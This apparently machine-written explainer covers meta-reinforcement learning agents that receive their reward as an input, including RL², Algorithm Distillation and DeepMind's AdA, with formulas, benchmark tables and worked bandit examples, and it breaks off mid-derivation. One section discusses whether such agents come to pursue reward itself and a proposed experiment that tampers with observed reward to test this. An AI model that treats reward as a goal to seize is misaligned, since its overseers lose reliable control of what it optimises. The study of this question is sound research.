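# Meta-reinforcement learning agents that receive reward as an observation

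## What does it mean for an agent to observe its reward?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with good scores become more frequent. In most RL, only the training algorithm receives the reward, not the network that chooses the actions. A smaller line of work, most of it since 2016, also gives the network the reward as an input, alongside observations such as a camera image or board position. If training covers many related tasks, it can produce a network that uses its recent rewards to change its behaviour, even after the training algorithm has stopped adjusting it. The best-known design of this kind is RL-squared (RL²), a form of meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which trains an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to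 a new one.

### Agent, policy and return

The agent is whatever chooses the actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the view from a robot's camera, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and generates a reward. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. Here the policy is a neural network, in effect a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, usually written θ. Changing the weights changes the policy, so training means finding good weights.

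"Good" has a definition. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for a little less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ at 0.99. An agent that needs 15 steps to reach a reward of 1 has a return of 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps has 0.84, so discounting mildly favours the quicker route. Standard RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

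One common way of finding it is the policy gradient. The agent acts for a while with its current weights. For each action it took, the algorithm works out which small change of the weights would have made that action more probable, and then makes that change in proportion to the return that followed. In the simplest version the update is

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | o; θ)

Here π(a | o; θ) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after observation o, ∇ gives the direction in which the log of that probability rises fastest, and α is a small step size. A positive return makes the actions before it more likely, with a larger effect for higher returns, and a negative return makes them less likely. Practical versions subtract an estimate of the expected return, so that a lower return than expected also makes an action less likely.

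The reward enters this formula as part of the multiplier G. The formula does not require the reward to also be one of the observations that the policy π takes as input.

### Two routes for one number

Reward can therefore be used in two ways. The training reward is the value used to compute the weight update, and the observed reward is the value given to the network as an input. In ordinary training the two are equal, because the environment produces one number and the designer uses it for both (the network usually receives it one step later, together with the next observation). After training ends, there are no more updates and so no training reward, but the network may still receive the observed reward.

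The general notation in *Reinforcement Learning* shows only the first route. The function that updates the agent's internal state takes the old state, the last action and the new observation. The function that updates the weights also takes the reward, and it runs on a slower time scale.

A two-armed bandit illustrates the difference. The player chooses between two levers without knowing their payout rates. In *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) used about the simplest version possible, in which one lever always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and the player has to find out which is which.

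Suppose the left lever gives 1 point per pull and the right lever gives 0. Consider first an agent that can learn from reward only through weight updates. It has a single weight θ and no inputs, and it pulls left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is one half at θ = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the first rewarded pull moves θ from 0 to 0.05 and raises the probability of pulling left from 50% to about 51%. A pull on the right lever leaves θ unchanged. On average, the agent collects about 5.3 of the 10 available points in its first ten pulls, and it needs roughly a hundred rewarded pulls before it chooses left nine times in ten. A larger step size would speed this up, but if the levers gave points only some of the time, it would also make the agent's behavior change sharply after every lucky pull. Everything the agent learns is stored in θ, so if θ is frozen, the agent keeps pulling left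 at the same rate even if someone swaps the levers.

The agent with both routes needs a different training regime, with its own terms. Each arrangement of the levers is a task, and the set of tasks with their probabilities is the task distribution. Here there are two tasks, each with probability one half. According to *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), tasks commonly share their states and actions but differ in which behaviour earns reward, how the environment responds, or where the agent starts. One run of a task is an episode, and a series of episodes on the same task is a trial. Alver and Precup count a single pull as an episode and ten pulls as a trial.

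The network also needs a memory. In a recurrent network, the memory is a set of internal values, separate from the weights, that the network updates at every step and carries over between episodes within a trial. Outer training, the slow process that changes the weights, runs over many trials and favours weights that earn a high return across whole trials. The weights are then frozen, so only the memory can change.

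On each pull after the first, this network receives the last lever it pulled and the resulting reward. Alver and Precup found that their trained RL-squared agents tried a random lever first and then chose the paying lever for the rest of the trial. The agents averaged 9.5 points out of 10, which is the best possible average without advance knowledge, since the first pull is worth half a point on average and the other nine are worth one each. With the same frozen weights, an agent stays with the left lever in one trial and switches to the right in another. Changing behaviour within a task without changing the weights is called in-context adaptation.

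Without the reward input, the same network can do no better than chance, which is 5 points, even with the same outer training and the same training reward. Left is the rewarded choice in half of the trials, and nothing the network receives differs between the two tasks. The training reward can shape how the network uses information, but once the weights are fixed, it provides no information about the current task.

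### Whether reward belongs in the observation

One might expect the mathematics of RL to settle whether an agent sees its reward. It leaves the point open. The simplest model of an environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), assumes that the agent sees the full state. The partially observable version, the POMDP, drops that assumption: the environment has a hidden state, and the agent receives observations that reveal only some of it. Meta-RL fits this model well, because the identity of the current task is hidden. (On this reading a whole trial counts as one long episode of the POMDP, which is one reason why the word "episode" shifts its meaning between papers.)

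A POMDP defines its reward function and observation function separately, so Alver and Precup write that the observation "may or may not contain" the reward. They cite *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Izadi and Precup, 2005). At the time, POMDP methods usually computed a belief state, a probability for each possible hidden state, from actions and observations alone. Izadi and Precup argued that rewards could help tell hidden states apart, and their method improved speed and solution quality on several standard problems.

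*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) takes a stricter view. It treats reward as a construct for ranking behaviours by how well they solve a task, not as part of the environment like states and observations. Designers often have rewards during training but not when the system is in use. An agent that sees reward can condition its behaviour on it or infer the hidden state from it, which the usual POMDP problem does not generally allow. The practical side of this objection seems right. If a person scores a robot's work in the laboratory but is absent where the robot is later used, a policy that relies on the scores will be missing an input. But the objection has little force for the bandit, where the player can see the coins come out.

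The case for including reward in the observation is even stronger in meta-RL. Beck and colleagues define the observation as the current state, the previous action and the previous reward, and note that POMDPs outside meta-RL do not include the reward. They include it because the hidden task has an unknown reward function. The agent needs some information about past rewards to learn which behavior is rewarded.

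How much information the reward input adds depends on the task. The final position of a chess game already shows who won, so a network that can read the board gains nothing from also receiving a reward of 1 or 0. In the bandit, the reward is the network's only evidence of how good an arm is.

There are also intermediate cases. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies environments that always generate a reward, but where a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. The agent's actions can affect which rewards are visible, and some may never be. An agent in this setting can plan to see more of its rewards as well as to earn more.

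### A report or a command

Return-conditioned transformers also receive a number that resembles an observed reward, but it serves a different purpose. These sequence models are built much like language models and learn from recordings of past behaviour. In training, the network sees each stretch of behaviour together with the return that followed it, and learns to predict the actions. In use, an operator enters a desired return, and the network produces the kind of actions that went with such returns in the recordings. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the closely related goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g), which receives a goal g in addition to the state s.

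A target return is an instruction given before the agent acts, whereas an observed reward is information about an action already taken. In the bandit, a target of 10 doesn't reveal which lever pays, but a reward of 0 after pulling the left lever does. The distinction is slightly less sharp in practice, because the usual design subtracts each reward from the target during the run, and a network could in principle recover its rewards from the falling target. Still, the operator of a return-conditioned network specifies a level of return. An RL-squared network receives no such instruction, so any tendency it has to aim at reward must have come from training.

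### Two meanings of "RL agent"

"RL agent" can mean an agent trained by RL or an agent that chooses its actions to maximise reward. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, is an RL agent in the second sense by definition, because it receives reward along with its observations and selects the action with the highest expected total reward. Whether a trained network maximises reward depends on the weights that training happened to produce.

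Textbooks often don't distinguish between the two meanings of "RL agent". *Reinforcement Learning* states that "the goal of the agent is to choose a policy" that maximises expected reward. This describes the problem that training is meant to solve, but doesn't specify what the trained network computes. Here, "RL agent" has only the training sense.

The AI safety essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that deep RL agents "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". It describes reward as acting on the network from outside, by reinforcing some computations over others. This account is easiest to accept when the network never receives reward as an input. If an agent is trained on reward and also receives it as an input, the network can use reward in its computations. That removes one obstacle to the agent valuing reward, but doesn't by itself mean that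 it does.

The bandit score doesn't show whether an agent trained to read reward comes to pursue it. A network that stays with a lever after a 1 and leaves it after a 0 may be using the number purely as evidence about which lever gives reward, or it may be choosing whatever it expects to bring the next 1. It scores 9.5 either way. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a blog post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, proposes training an agent with its previous reward in the observation, modifying the observed reward at test time, and measuring how far the agent continues to optimise the original one. This test may not distinguish the two cases, because a network that treats reward only as evidence would also follow a false number if nothing in its training had made the number unreliable.

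## How is an RL-squared agent built and trained?

Two groups published this design at about the same time. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) named it in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) called it deep meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*.

Duan and colleagues wanted deep RL agents to learn from less experience. The best Atari agents of the time played tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly 40 days of continuous play, while the human player in the same experiment needed two hours. They attributed most of the gap to prior knowledge, which a person brings to a new game and an untrained network lacks. Bayesian RL can in principle supply this knowledge, but computing it exactly is feasible only for the simplest problems. Duan and colleagues instead used an ordinary, slow RL algorithm to train a network that would learn new tasks quickly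 using its memory. The "squared" in the name refers to this use of one RL process to train another.

### One trial, step by step

The method requires a way to sample tasks, but not a formula for the task distribution. Each trial uses one sampled task for n episodes, and each episode begins from a fresh starting state.

At each step within an episode, the network outputs an action aₜ. The environment computes the reward rₜ, moves to the next state sₜ₊₁ and sets a termination flag dₜ, which is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. The network then receives (sₜ₊₁, aₜ, rₜ, dₜ) and combines this input with its memory to choose the next action. For example, after a winning pull on the third arm of a five-armed bandit, the input contains 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 for the action, 1 for the reward and a constant 0 for the state, since a bandit has none. On the first step of a trial, the network receives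 placeholder values for the action, reward and flag because there is no previous step.

The network receives its previous action along with the reward, because the reward would be of little use without the action that earned it. The agent draws each action at random from the probabilities that the network outputs, so the network's memory doesn't already contain the choice. The termination flag lets the network distinguish a reset to a new starting state from a move that its own action caused.

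The memory carries over between episodes within a trial, so the agent can use what earlier episodes revealed about the task. It returns to its initial value between trials, which prevents the agent from carrying facts about one task into the next, where they may be false. Duan and colleagues also tried resetting part of the memory at the start of each episode but saw no improvement.

In short pseudocode, the whole procedure is:

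```
repeat many times:
    for each trial in a batch:
        draw a task M from the task distribution
        h ← initial memory
        a, r, d ← placeholders
        for each of n episodes:
            s ← a starting state of M
            until the episode ends:
                h ← network(h, s, a, r, d; θ)
                draw action a from the probabilities given by h
                s, r, d ← result of action a in M
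    adjust θ to raise the total discounted reward per trial
freeze θ
```

The network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the memory each new input overwrites. The gates make the network easier to train over long sequences, where the training signal otherwise tends to vanish or explode. In the bandit experiments the memory had 256 units. A final layer turns the memory into a probability for each action.

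### What outer training maximises

The last line of the outer loop contains the main departure from ordinary RL. Beck and colleagues write the RL-squared objective as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

J(θ) = E_M E_τ [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

M is a task drawn from the task distribution, τ is the record of one trial on that task with weights θ, and the sum runs over every step of all n episodes. An ordinary RL objective would sum over the steps of a single episode.

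Summing reward across the whole trial, rather than a single episode, gives the agent a reason to explore. Suppose an agent has two episodes to find a target in an unfamiliar maze. Searching carefully in the first episode may lower its reward there, but taking a direct route in the second can make up for the loss, since both episodes count toward the same total. Some other meta-RL methods leave the first few episodes out of the objective, so the agent can explore in them without penalty. RL-squared counts every episode, so the agent has to weigh each exploratory step against the reward it gives up.

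Duan and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) as the outer algorithm. TRPO is a policy gradient method that limits how far one update may change the action probabilities. A second GRU estimates the expected return, which TRPO subtracts from the actual return to reduce noise in the updates. For the bandits, they used a discount factor of 0.99 and up to 1,000 updates with a batch size of 250,000. They allowed up to 10,000 updates for a harder set of random problems. TRPO has no component for meta-learning, so any fast learning must come from the task distribution, the recurrent network's memory and its inputs.

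### The DeepMind version and its supervised ancestor

Wang and colleagues used the same arrangement with a different network and training algorithm. Their network was a long short-term memory (LSTM), another gated recurrent design, with 48 units in the bandit experiments. They trained it with advantage actor-critic, a policy gradient method in which the network that chooses the actions also estimates the expected return. In the bandit experiments, the network received the last action, the last reward and the number of the current pull. In tasks with states or images, it also received the current observation. They do not list a termination flag among the inputs. For testing, they froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and ran the network on newly drawn tasks, sometimes from a slightly altered distribution.

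Wang and colleagues trace the idea to work by Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues in 2001 on supervised learning, where the training data contain the correct answers. In one version, a network has to predict a value y for each x it receives. Each sequence uses a different function from the same family to produce y from x. Along with each new x, the network receives the correct y for the previous x. Training on many sequences tunes the network to the family, and it can then approximate a new function within a few examples, even with its weights held constant.

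RL-squared replaces the previous correct answer with the previous action and its reward, which are less informative. The correct answer would be the same whatever the network guessed, while the reward describes only the action the agent took and doesn't show what rewards other actions would have produced. Duan and colleagues point out that an RL-squared agent therefore has to learn to explore as well as to use what it has found, which is usually not a concern in supervised learning.

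### Results on bandits

Bandits make a good first test because mathematicians have studied them for decades and have strong methods for comparison. Duan and colleagues gave each arm its own probability of paying 1, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They compared RL-squared with several hand-designed strategies:

- Greedy pulls the arm with the best average so far.
- UCB1 adds a bonus for arms it has seldom tried.
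- Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw.
- The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it.

Duan and colleagues gave the Gittins and Thompson methods the true distribution of payout rates and tuned every method's settings separately for each row below. The scores are total rewards, averaged over 1,000 bandits.

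| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
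| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The ten-pull results are a weak test of exploration, since the greedy strategy comes within 0.3 points of the best score. With 100 pulls, greedy falls well behind and RL-squared roughly equals the Gittins index. With five arms, RL-squared scores slightly higher than the index (78.7 against 78.3). This is possible because the Gittins index is optimal for an endless bandit with discounted rewards, but Duan and colleagues computed it approximately and scored it on a fixed number of pulls.

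With 500 pulls, RL-squared falls behind Gittins. The gap is widest with 50 arms, where RL-squared collects a reward of 438.9 and Gittins collects 463.7. RL-squared's improvement over random play is about 88% of Gittins's in that setting. UCB1 also beats RL-squared there, with 457.6.

The shortfall could have arisen because a GRU of this size can't carry out a strategy as good as Gittins, or because outer training with TRPO failed to find the right weights. To find out which, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture with supervised learning on records of the Gittins strategy in use. The resulting network performed as well as the Gittins strategy on new bandits, so suitable weights existed and outer training by RL had failed to find them.

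The discount factor may have contributed. At 0.99 per step, a reward 400 pulls ahead counts for less than 2% of an immediate one, so training gives little credit to early exploration that increases reward late in the trial. Duan and colleagues don't test this explanation and conclude only that better outer algorithms should help.

The comparable experiment by Wang and colleagues used two independent arms and 100 pulls per trial. They trained each agent on 20,000 such trials and tested it on 300 new ones. They measured cumulative regret, the reward an agent is expected to lose by not always pulling the best arm:

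R = Σₜ (μ* − μₐₜ)

where μ* is the payout rate of the best arm and μₐₜ is that of the arm pulled at step t. The trained agents had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, and higher regret than Gittins. This ordering describes well-tuned agents. Wang and colleagues sampled 100 combinations of learning rate and discount factor, picked the best five on half of the test trials and reported the average of those five on the other half. (When they removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.)

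Both groups found that a generic network, trained by a generic algorithm, came close to the best hand-designed strategies for trials of about 100 pulls. The bandits in these comparisons had unrelated arms, which suits the standard strategies. Wang and colleagues were more interested in bandits with hidden structure that a trained network could learn to exploit.

### Random problems and mazes

In a bandit, a pull doesn't affect the reward from the next pull. To include tasks in which actions affect later rewards, Duan and colleagues generated random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. Each task had its own random transition probabilities and its own average reward for each action in each state, with noise added to every reward. An episode lasted ten steps and always began in the same state.

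The table compares RL-squared with the best-performing hand-designed method at each trial length, which was either BEB or OPSRL. BEB adds a bonus for rarely visited states and actions. OPSRL is an optimistic variant of Thompson sampling that plans with MDPs sampled from its current posterior distribution.

| Episodes per trial | Random | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.1 | 150.2 (BEB) | 156.2 |
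| 25 | 250.2 | 427.8 (BEB) | 445.7 |
| 50 | 499.7 | 930.7 (OPSRL) | 936.1 |
| 75 | 749.9 | 1449.2 (OPSRL) | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 999.4 | 1973.9 (OPSRL) | 1913.7 |

Duan and colleagues attribute RL-squared's lead in short trials to the lack of data. Ten episodes give the agent only 100 steps, too few to estimate the whole MDP well, so it does better to stop exploring early and use what it has learned. The hand-designed methods explore as if they had more time, whereas outer training fits RL-squared to the actual length of the trial. In longer trials the hand-designed methods do better, as they did in the bandits, and Duan and colleagues again suspect that the outer problem has become too hard for the training algorithm.

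The largest experiment tested whether the design could also work from images. The agent had two episodes to find a target in a 3D maze. It received +1 for reaching the target, −0.04 for every step and −0.001 for hitting a wall. On new small mazes, successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and the second run took no more steps than the first in 91.7% of mazes. On larger mazes than any in training, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8 steps, and the second run took no more steps than the first in 71.4% of mazes.

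These results come from the best training run, and performance varied greatly with the random initial weights. Even the best agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. This experiment is also weaker evidence about the reward input than the bandit experiments, because the target was a visible red block and the agent could have remembered its position from the images.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

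Duan and colleagues expected very long trials to require both a better network and a better outer algorithm. The design works with any policy that can use the whole history of a trial, so the network doesn't have to be a GRU. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can access stored records of many earlier steps instead of compressing them all into a fixed-size memory.

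DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, used a transformer in its Adaptive Agent (AdA). AdA acts in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. In a typical task, certain objects turn into others when they touch, under rules that the task may hide from the player, and the agent has to produce or place the right object. During training it gets between one and six attempts at each task, each 10 to 40 seconds long, and keeps its memory throughout. (The team calls one attempt a "trial" and the whole series an "episode", the reverse of Duan's usage.)

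At each step, AdA receives the camera image, an encoding of the goal, information about its hand and the time, any visible rules, its previous action and its previous reward. The observed reward matters less than in a bandit because AdA already knows its goal from the encoding and earns reward exactly when that goal is satisfied. It mostly has to discover how the objects behave, though a reward still confirms that an attempt has worked.

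AdA's outer algorithm, Muesli, also trains part of the network to predict the rewards of the next few steps. AdA therefore uses reward in three ways: as an input, as part of the return that training maximises, and as a prediction target.

The version for single-player tasks has 353 million parameters. It trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, with an automatic curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of its ability. For the first four billion steps, it also learned to imitate a smaller agent trained earlier. On 1,000 new tasks, its final score improved with the number of attempts in over 80% of cases. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

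The team also trained a plain recurrent network of the same total size, which failed to adapt in this environment. Giving the recurrent network attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back at earlier inputs, recovered most of the difference. This supports the expectation that long trials need a better memory.

In their May 2026 survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz call RL² the first landmark among memory-based meta-learners and trace the development of these learners from RL² to AdA. They add that large general-purpose models increasingly adapt, without special training, in ways that meta-RL researchers used to engineer. They think it is still hard to judge how much of this adaptation is genuine meta-learning.

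### Learning from records of learning

The supervised control by Duan and colleagues showed that a network can learn a bandit strategy by imitation. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a general method, in which the network imitates a reinforcement learning algorithm as it learns, rather than an expert.

Algorithm Distillation first runs an ordinary RL algorithm separately on many tasks and saves everything that happens, from the clumsy first episodes to the skilled last ones. A transformer then receives stretches of these records and learns to predict each next action. Its loss is

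L(θ) = −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ)

where oₜ is the current observation, hₜ₋₁ is the preceding history of observations, actions and rewards, and the sum runs over all steps of all records. Because the learner in the records keeps improving, the transformer can predict its actions accurately only if it captures how past results lead to better behaviour.

The loss contains no reward term. The original RL algorithm used reward to update its own weights, but training does not adjust the transformer's weights to increase reward. The transformer receives reward only as part of the history, so it has an observed reward but no training reward. It also receives no target return, unlike the return-conditioned transformers that resemble it in other ways.

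Laskin and colleagues tested the method in a dark room, a 9 × 9 grid in which the agent observes its own position but not the goal's. Its only information about the goal is a reward of 1 when it gets there. With its weights frozen, the transformer explored, found the goal and returned to it in later episodes. It needed a context of two to four episodes to learn near-optimally. In this and similar grid tasks, it matched RL-squared agents that had trained for a billion steps, and in a 3D water maze its performance was within 13% of theirs.

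A second transformer received the same kinds of input but was trained only on expert behaviour. In most of the tasks, it failed to explore or improve. Having reward in the input was not enough to teach it to do so, because expert records contain rewards but no examples of an agent learning from them.

Two agents that observe the same rewards can respond to them differently depending on how they were trained. In an experiment comparing Algorithm Distillation with RL-squared on bandits, the odd-numbered arms held the reward 95% of the time during training, and the even-numbered arms held it 95% of the time at test. Both agents did well on bandits like those in training. After the switch, Algorithm Distillation still performed almost as well as UCB, the strategy it was trained to imitate, while RL-squared did not adapt successfully. A likely reason is that RL-squared had learned to favour odd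 arms because this raised its reward during training, while Algorithm Distillation had imitated UCB, which has no such preference.

### Reward inputs outside meta-RL

Some agents have received reward as an input although their developers did not call them meta-RL. One is a navigation agent that Piotr Mirowski and colleagues published in 2016. It moved through a maze with a fixed layout and a goal that changed place in every run. Its stacked LSTM received the last action and last reward along with the image. The agent took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits in the same run. A network without memory that received only the image showed no such improvement. The agent had a memory, a set of related tasks and a reward input, and Wang and colleagues count it as an example of meta-learning.

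R2D2, a recurrent agent for Atari and 3D games, is a less clear case. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski et al., 2019) reports that it exceeded human performance in 52 of 57 Atari games. According to a technical blog post by Sherwin Chen, its recurrent network also takes the previous action and reward as input. The documentation of DI-engine, an open-source RL library, is consistent with this, since it mentions that the library's version of R2D2 omits both inputs. But an Atari game's scoring rules are the same in every run, so a network trained on one game has far less to learn from its recent rewards than one that faces a new bandit in every trial.

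The published descriptions of how two other large agents train don't establish whether the network receives its own reward as an input. In *IMPALA* (2018), many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their states, actions and rewards to a central learner, which needs the rewards to compute weight updates. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) trains one network to produce a family of policies, from very exploratory to purely exploitative.

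## Why does training make the network use past rewards?

A network can ignore any input by giving it weights near zero. At the start of outer training, the reward is treated like any other input, yet the bandit agents come to depend on it for almost every choice. The objective contains no bonus for using the reward input, so this dependence must result from applying the policy gradient to a policy with memory.

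### One reward, two places in the gradient

The simple policy gradient used π(a | o; θ), a policy that depends only on the current observation. In RL-squared each choice depends on everything that has happened in the trial so far. Write this history as

Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, o₁, a₁, r₁, …, oₜ)

The probability of a complete trial on a given task is a long product. Some of its factors are the network's action probabilities π(aₜ | Hₜ; θ), and the rest are the environment's probabilities for the next observation and reward. The log of the product is a sum, and the environment's terms in that sum do not contain θ, so they vanish on differentiation. This leaves

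∇J(θ) = E_M E_τ [ Σₜ Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | Hₜ; θ) ]

with Gₜ = γᵗrₜ + γᵗ⁺¹rₜ₊₁ + …, a sum that runs to the end of the trial. Rewards from before step t are missing from Gₜ because the action aₜ could not have affected them.

A single reward, such as r₃, enters the formula in two ways. It is part of the multipliers G₀, G₁, G₂ and G₃, so it helps determine how much the update strengthens or weakens the first four actions, which may have caused it. It is also part of H₄, H₅ and every later history, which the network receives as inputs, so it can influence all later actions.

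The input role involves the network's memory. Call the memory mₜ, with mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁; θ). To find out how a weight affected the action aₜ, the training algorithm works backwards from the action through mₜ, mₜ₋₁ and so on, to the step at which each input arrived. This procedure is called backpropagation through time. Suppose that one weight, u, multiplies the reward as it enters the memory. The gradient on u is then the expected value of a sum of terms of the form

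Gₜ · S(t, k) · rₖ, for every k earlier than t

where S(t, k) measures how much the log-probability of the action aₜ would change with a small change in what entered the memory just after step k. Each term multiplies an early reward by a later return. Training therefore strengthens a response to reward when the response made some later action more likely and that action tended to pay well.

In these terms the algorithm treats rₖ as a fixed number, like the brightness of a pixel. It does not compute a gradient through the environment to find how rₖ could have been larger. Only the multiplier, which applies to the actions up to step k, makes behaviour that produces more reward more likely.

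The backward pass also has to reach far enough. In the main bandit experiments by Wang and colleagues, it covered all 100 pulls of a trial. A comparison by Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024), in *MAMBA*, gives an idea of what a shorter reach costs. MAMBA is a meta-RL agent based on Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on imagined experience. Dreamer trains on stretches of 64 steps that start at random points, so it loses whatever earlier rewards revealed about the task. MAMBA processes each trial from its first step. In a grid of three rooms with hidden goals, the full history raised the average return from 142.6 to 156.2, and with six rooms from 71.0 to 94.5. (MAMBA's memory learns by predicting observations and rewards, not from the policy gradient, but it needs the history for the same reason.)

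Longer training sequences do not always help. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) varied the length in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*. On a simulated running robot with a hidden target speed, increasing the length from 64 steps to 400 improved the return from −85.2 to −74.6. On a hopping robot with hidden physical properties, cutting the length from 64 to 5 raised the success rate outside the training range from 0.29 to 0.42. A few steps may be enough to reveal how heavy or slippery a robot is, and if so, a longer sequence mainly makes training harder.

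### Two pulls, worked out

A two-armed bandit shows how the task distribution determines what the gradient does with the reward input. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent pulls twice, and the first pull is random, so only the second needs a policy. Let x be +1 if the first outcome suggests that arm 1 is better (arm 1 gave a reward, or arm 2 did not) and −1 if it suggests that arm 2 is better. On the second pull, the agent takes arm 1 with probability σ(c + wx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), c is a fixed preference for arm 1, and w is the weight on the evidence.

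The evidence x combines the first action with its reward, and neither is useful alone. If the arm is unknown, a payout is equally likely in both tasks. A real network has to learn to combine the two, whereas here x is given.

Start from c = w = 0, so that the agent picks each arm half the time. When the second pull pays, the update changes c by +α/2 if the agent took arm 1 and by −α/2 if it took arm 2. The change in w is the same number multiplied by x. Now take two successful trials from the same batch:

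- Arm 1 is good, x is +1, and the agent takes arm 1 and wins. Both c and w rise by α/2.
- Arm 2 is good, x is −1, and the agent takes arm 2 and wins. Now c falls by α/2, but w rises by α/2 again, because the two minus signs cancel.

The changes in c cancel out because a general preference for arm 1 doesn't increase the agent's reward. The changes in w add up because the agent gets more reward when it chooses the arm that the evidence favors.

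Averaging over all outcomes gives the expected reward of the second pull. If arm 1 is the good arm in every trial, it is

J = 0.1 + 0.8 · [0.9 σ(c + w) + 0.1 σ(c − w)]

If each arm is good in half of the trials, it is

J = 0.5 + 0.32 · [σ(c + w) − σ(c − w)]

The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, which gives the first gradients in the table. The other rows come from repeated small steps of gradient ascent.

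| | Arm 1 always good | Good arm varies |
|---|---|---|
| First gradient on c | 0.20 | 0 |
| First gradient on w | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Long-run value of c | keeps growing | 0 |
| Long-run value of w | about 1.1 | keeps growing |
| Limit of expected reward | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Best possible with w held at 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

An agent that always follows the evidence picks the good arm nine times in ten and the bad arm one time in ten, which gives the limit of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

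The first gradient on w is 0.16 in both columns, but for different reasons. When arm 1 is always good, x is +1 in 90% of trials and averages 0.8. Because x is nearly constant, w acts like a second copy of c and receives 0.8 times c's gradient. When the good arm varies, x averages zero, and the whole gradient comes from the match between x and the arm that gives reward. The first update to w therefore doesn't show whether the agent is learning to use reward as evidence.

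The difference appears later in training. In the fixed task, c becomes large, and the slope of σ at a large value z is close to e^(−z). The gradient on w is then proportional to 0.9e^(−w) − 0.1e^w, which is zero when e^(2w) = 9, or w = ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.1. Training first raises w to about 1.27 before it falls back towards this value. Once c reaches 6, the agent takes arm 1 with probability 99.9% after a favourable first outcome and 99.3% after an unfavourable one.

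Training on the fixed task therefore produces a weight on reward, but c outweighs it. Someone inspecting the trained weights would find a clear response to reward and could easily overestimate its importance. Inverting the observed reward would barely change this agent's choices, but it would make the agent trained on the varied task choose the wrong arm nine times in ten.

### When reading reward pays

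Most task distributions lie between these two. Suppose arm 1 is the good arm in a fraction q of the trials, with q at least one half. An agent that follows the evidence earns 0.82 whatever q is, and an agent that always takes arm 1 earns 0.1 + 0.8q. They earn the same amount at q = 0.9. Above that, a single bad outcome is not enough evidence to outweigh the prior, so the best policy ignores the reward even though the tasks still differ. A longer trial gives the agent more evidence and moves the threshold closer to 1.

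Even large differences between tasks don't make the reward input useful if something else identifies the task. For example, we can add a lamp to the varied bandit that always shows which arm is good, and give the network an input z that is +1 when the lamp shows arm 1 and −1 when it shows arm 2. Relabelling the arms by the lamp turns this into the fixed task, with the weight on z replacing c. The lamp weight grows without limit, the reward weight again settles near 1.1, and the expected reward approaches 0.90 with or without the reward input.

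For a single remaining choice, the general condition is short. Let H⁻ be the history with the rewards taken out. The value of having the rewards is

E[ maxₐ E(r | a, H) ] − E[ maxₐ E(r | a, H⁻) ]

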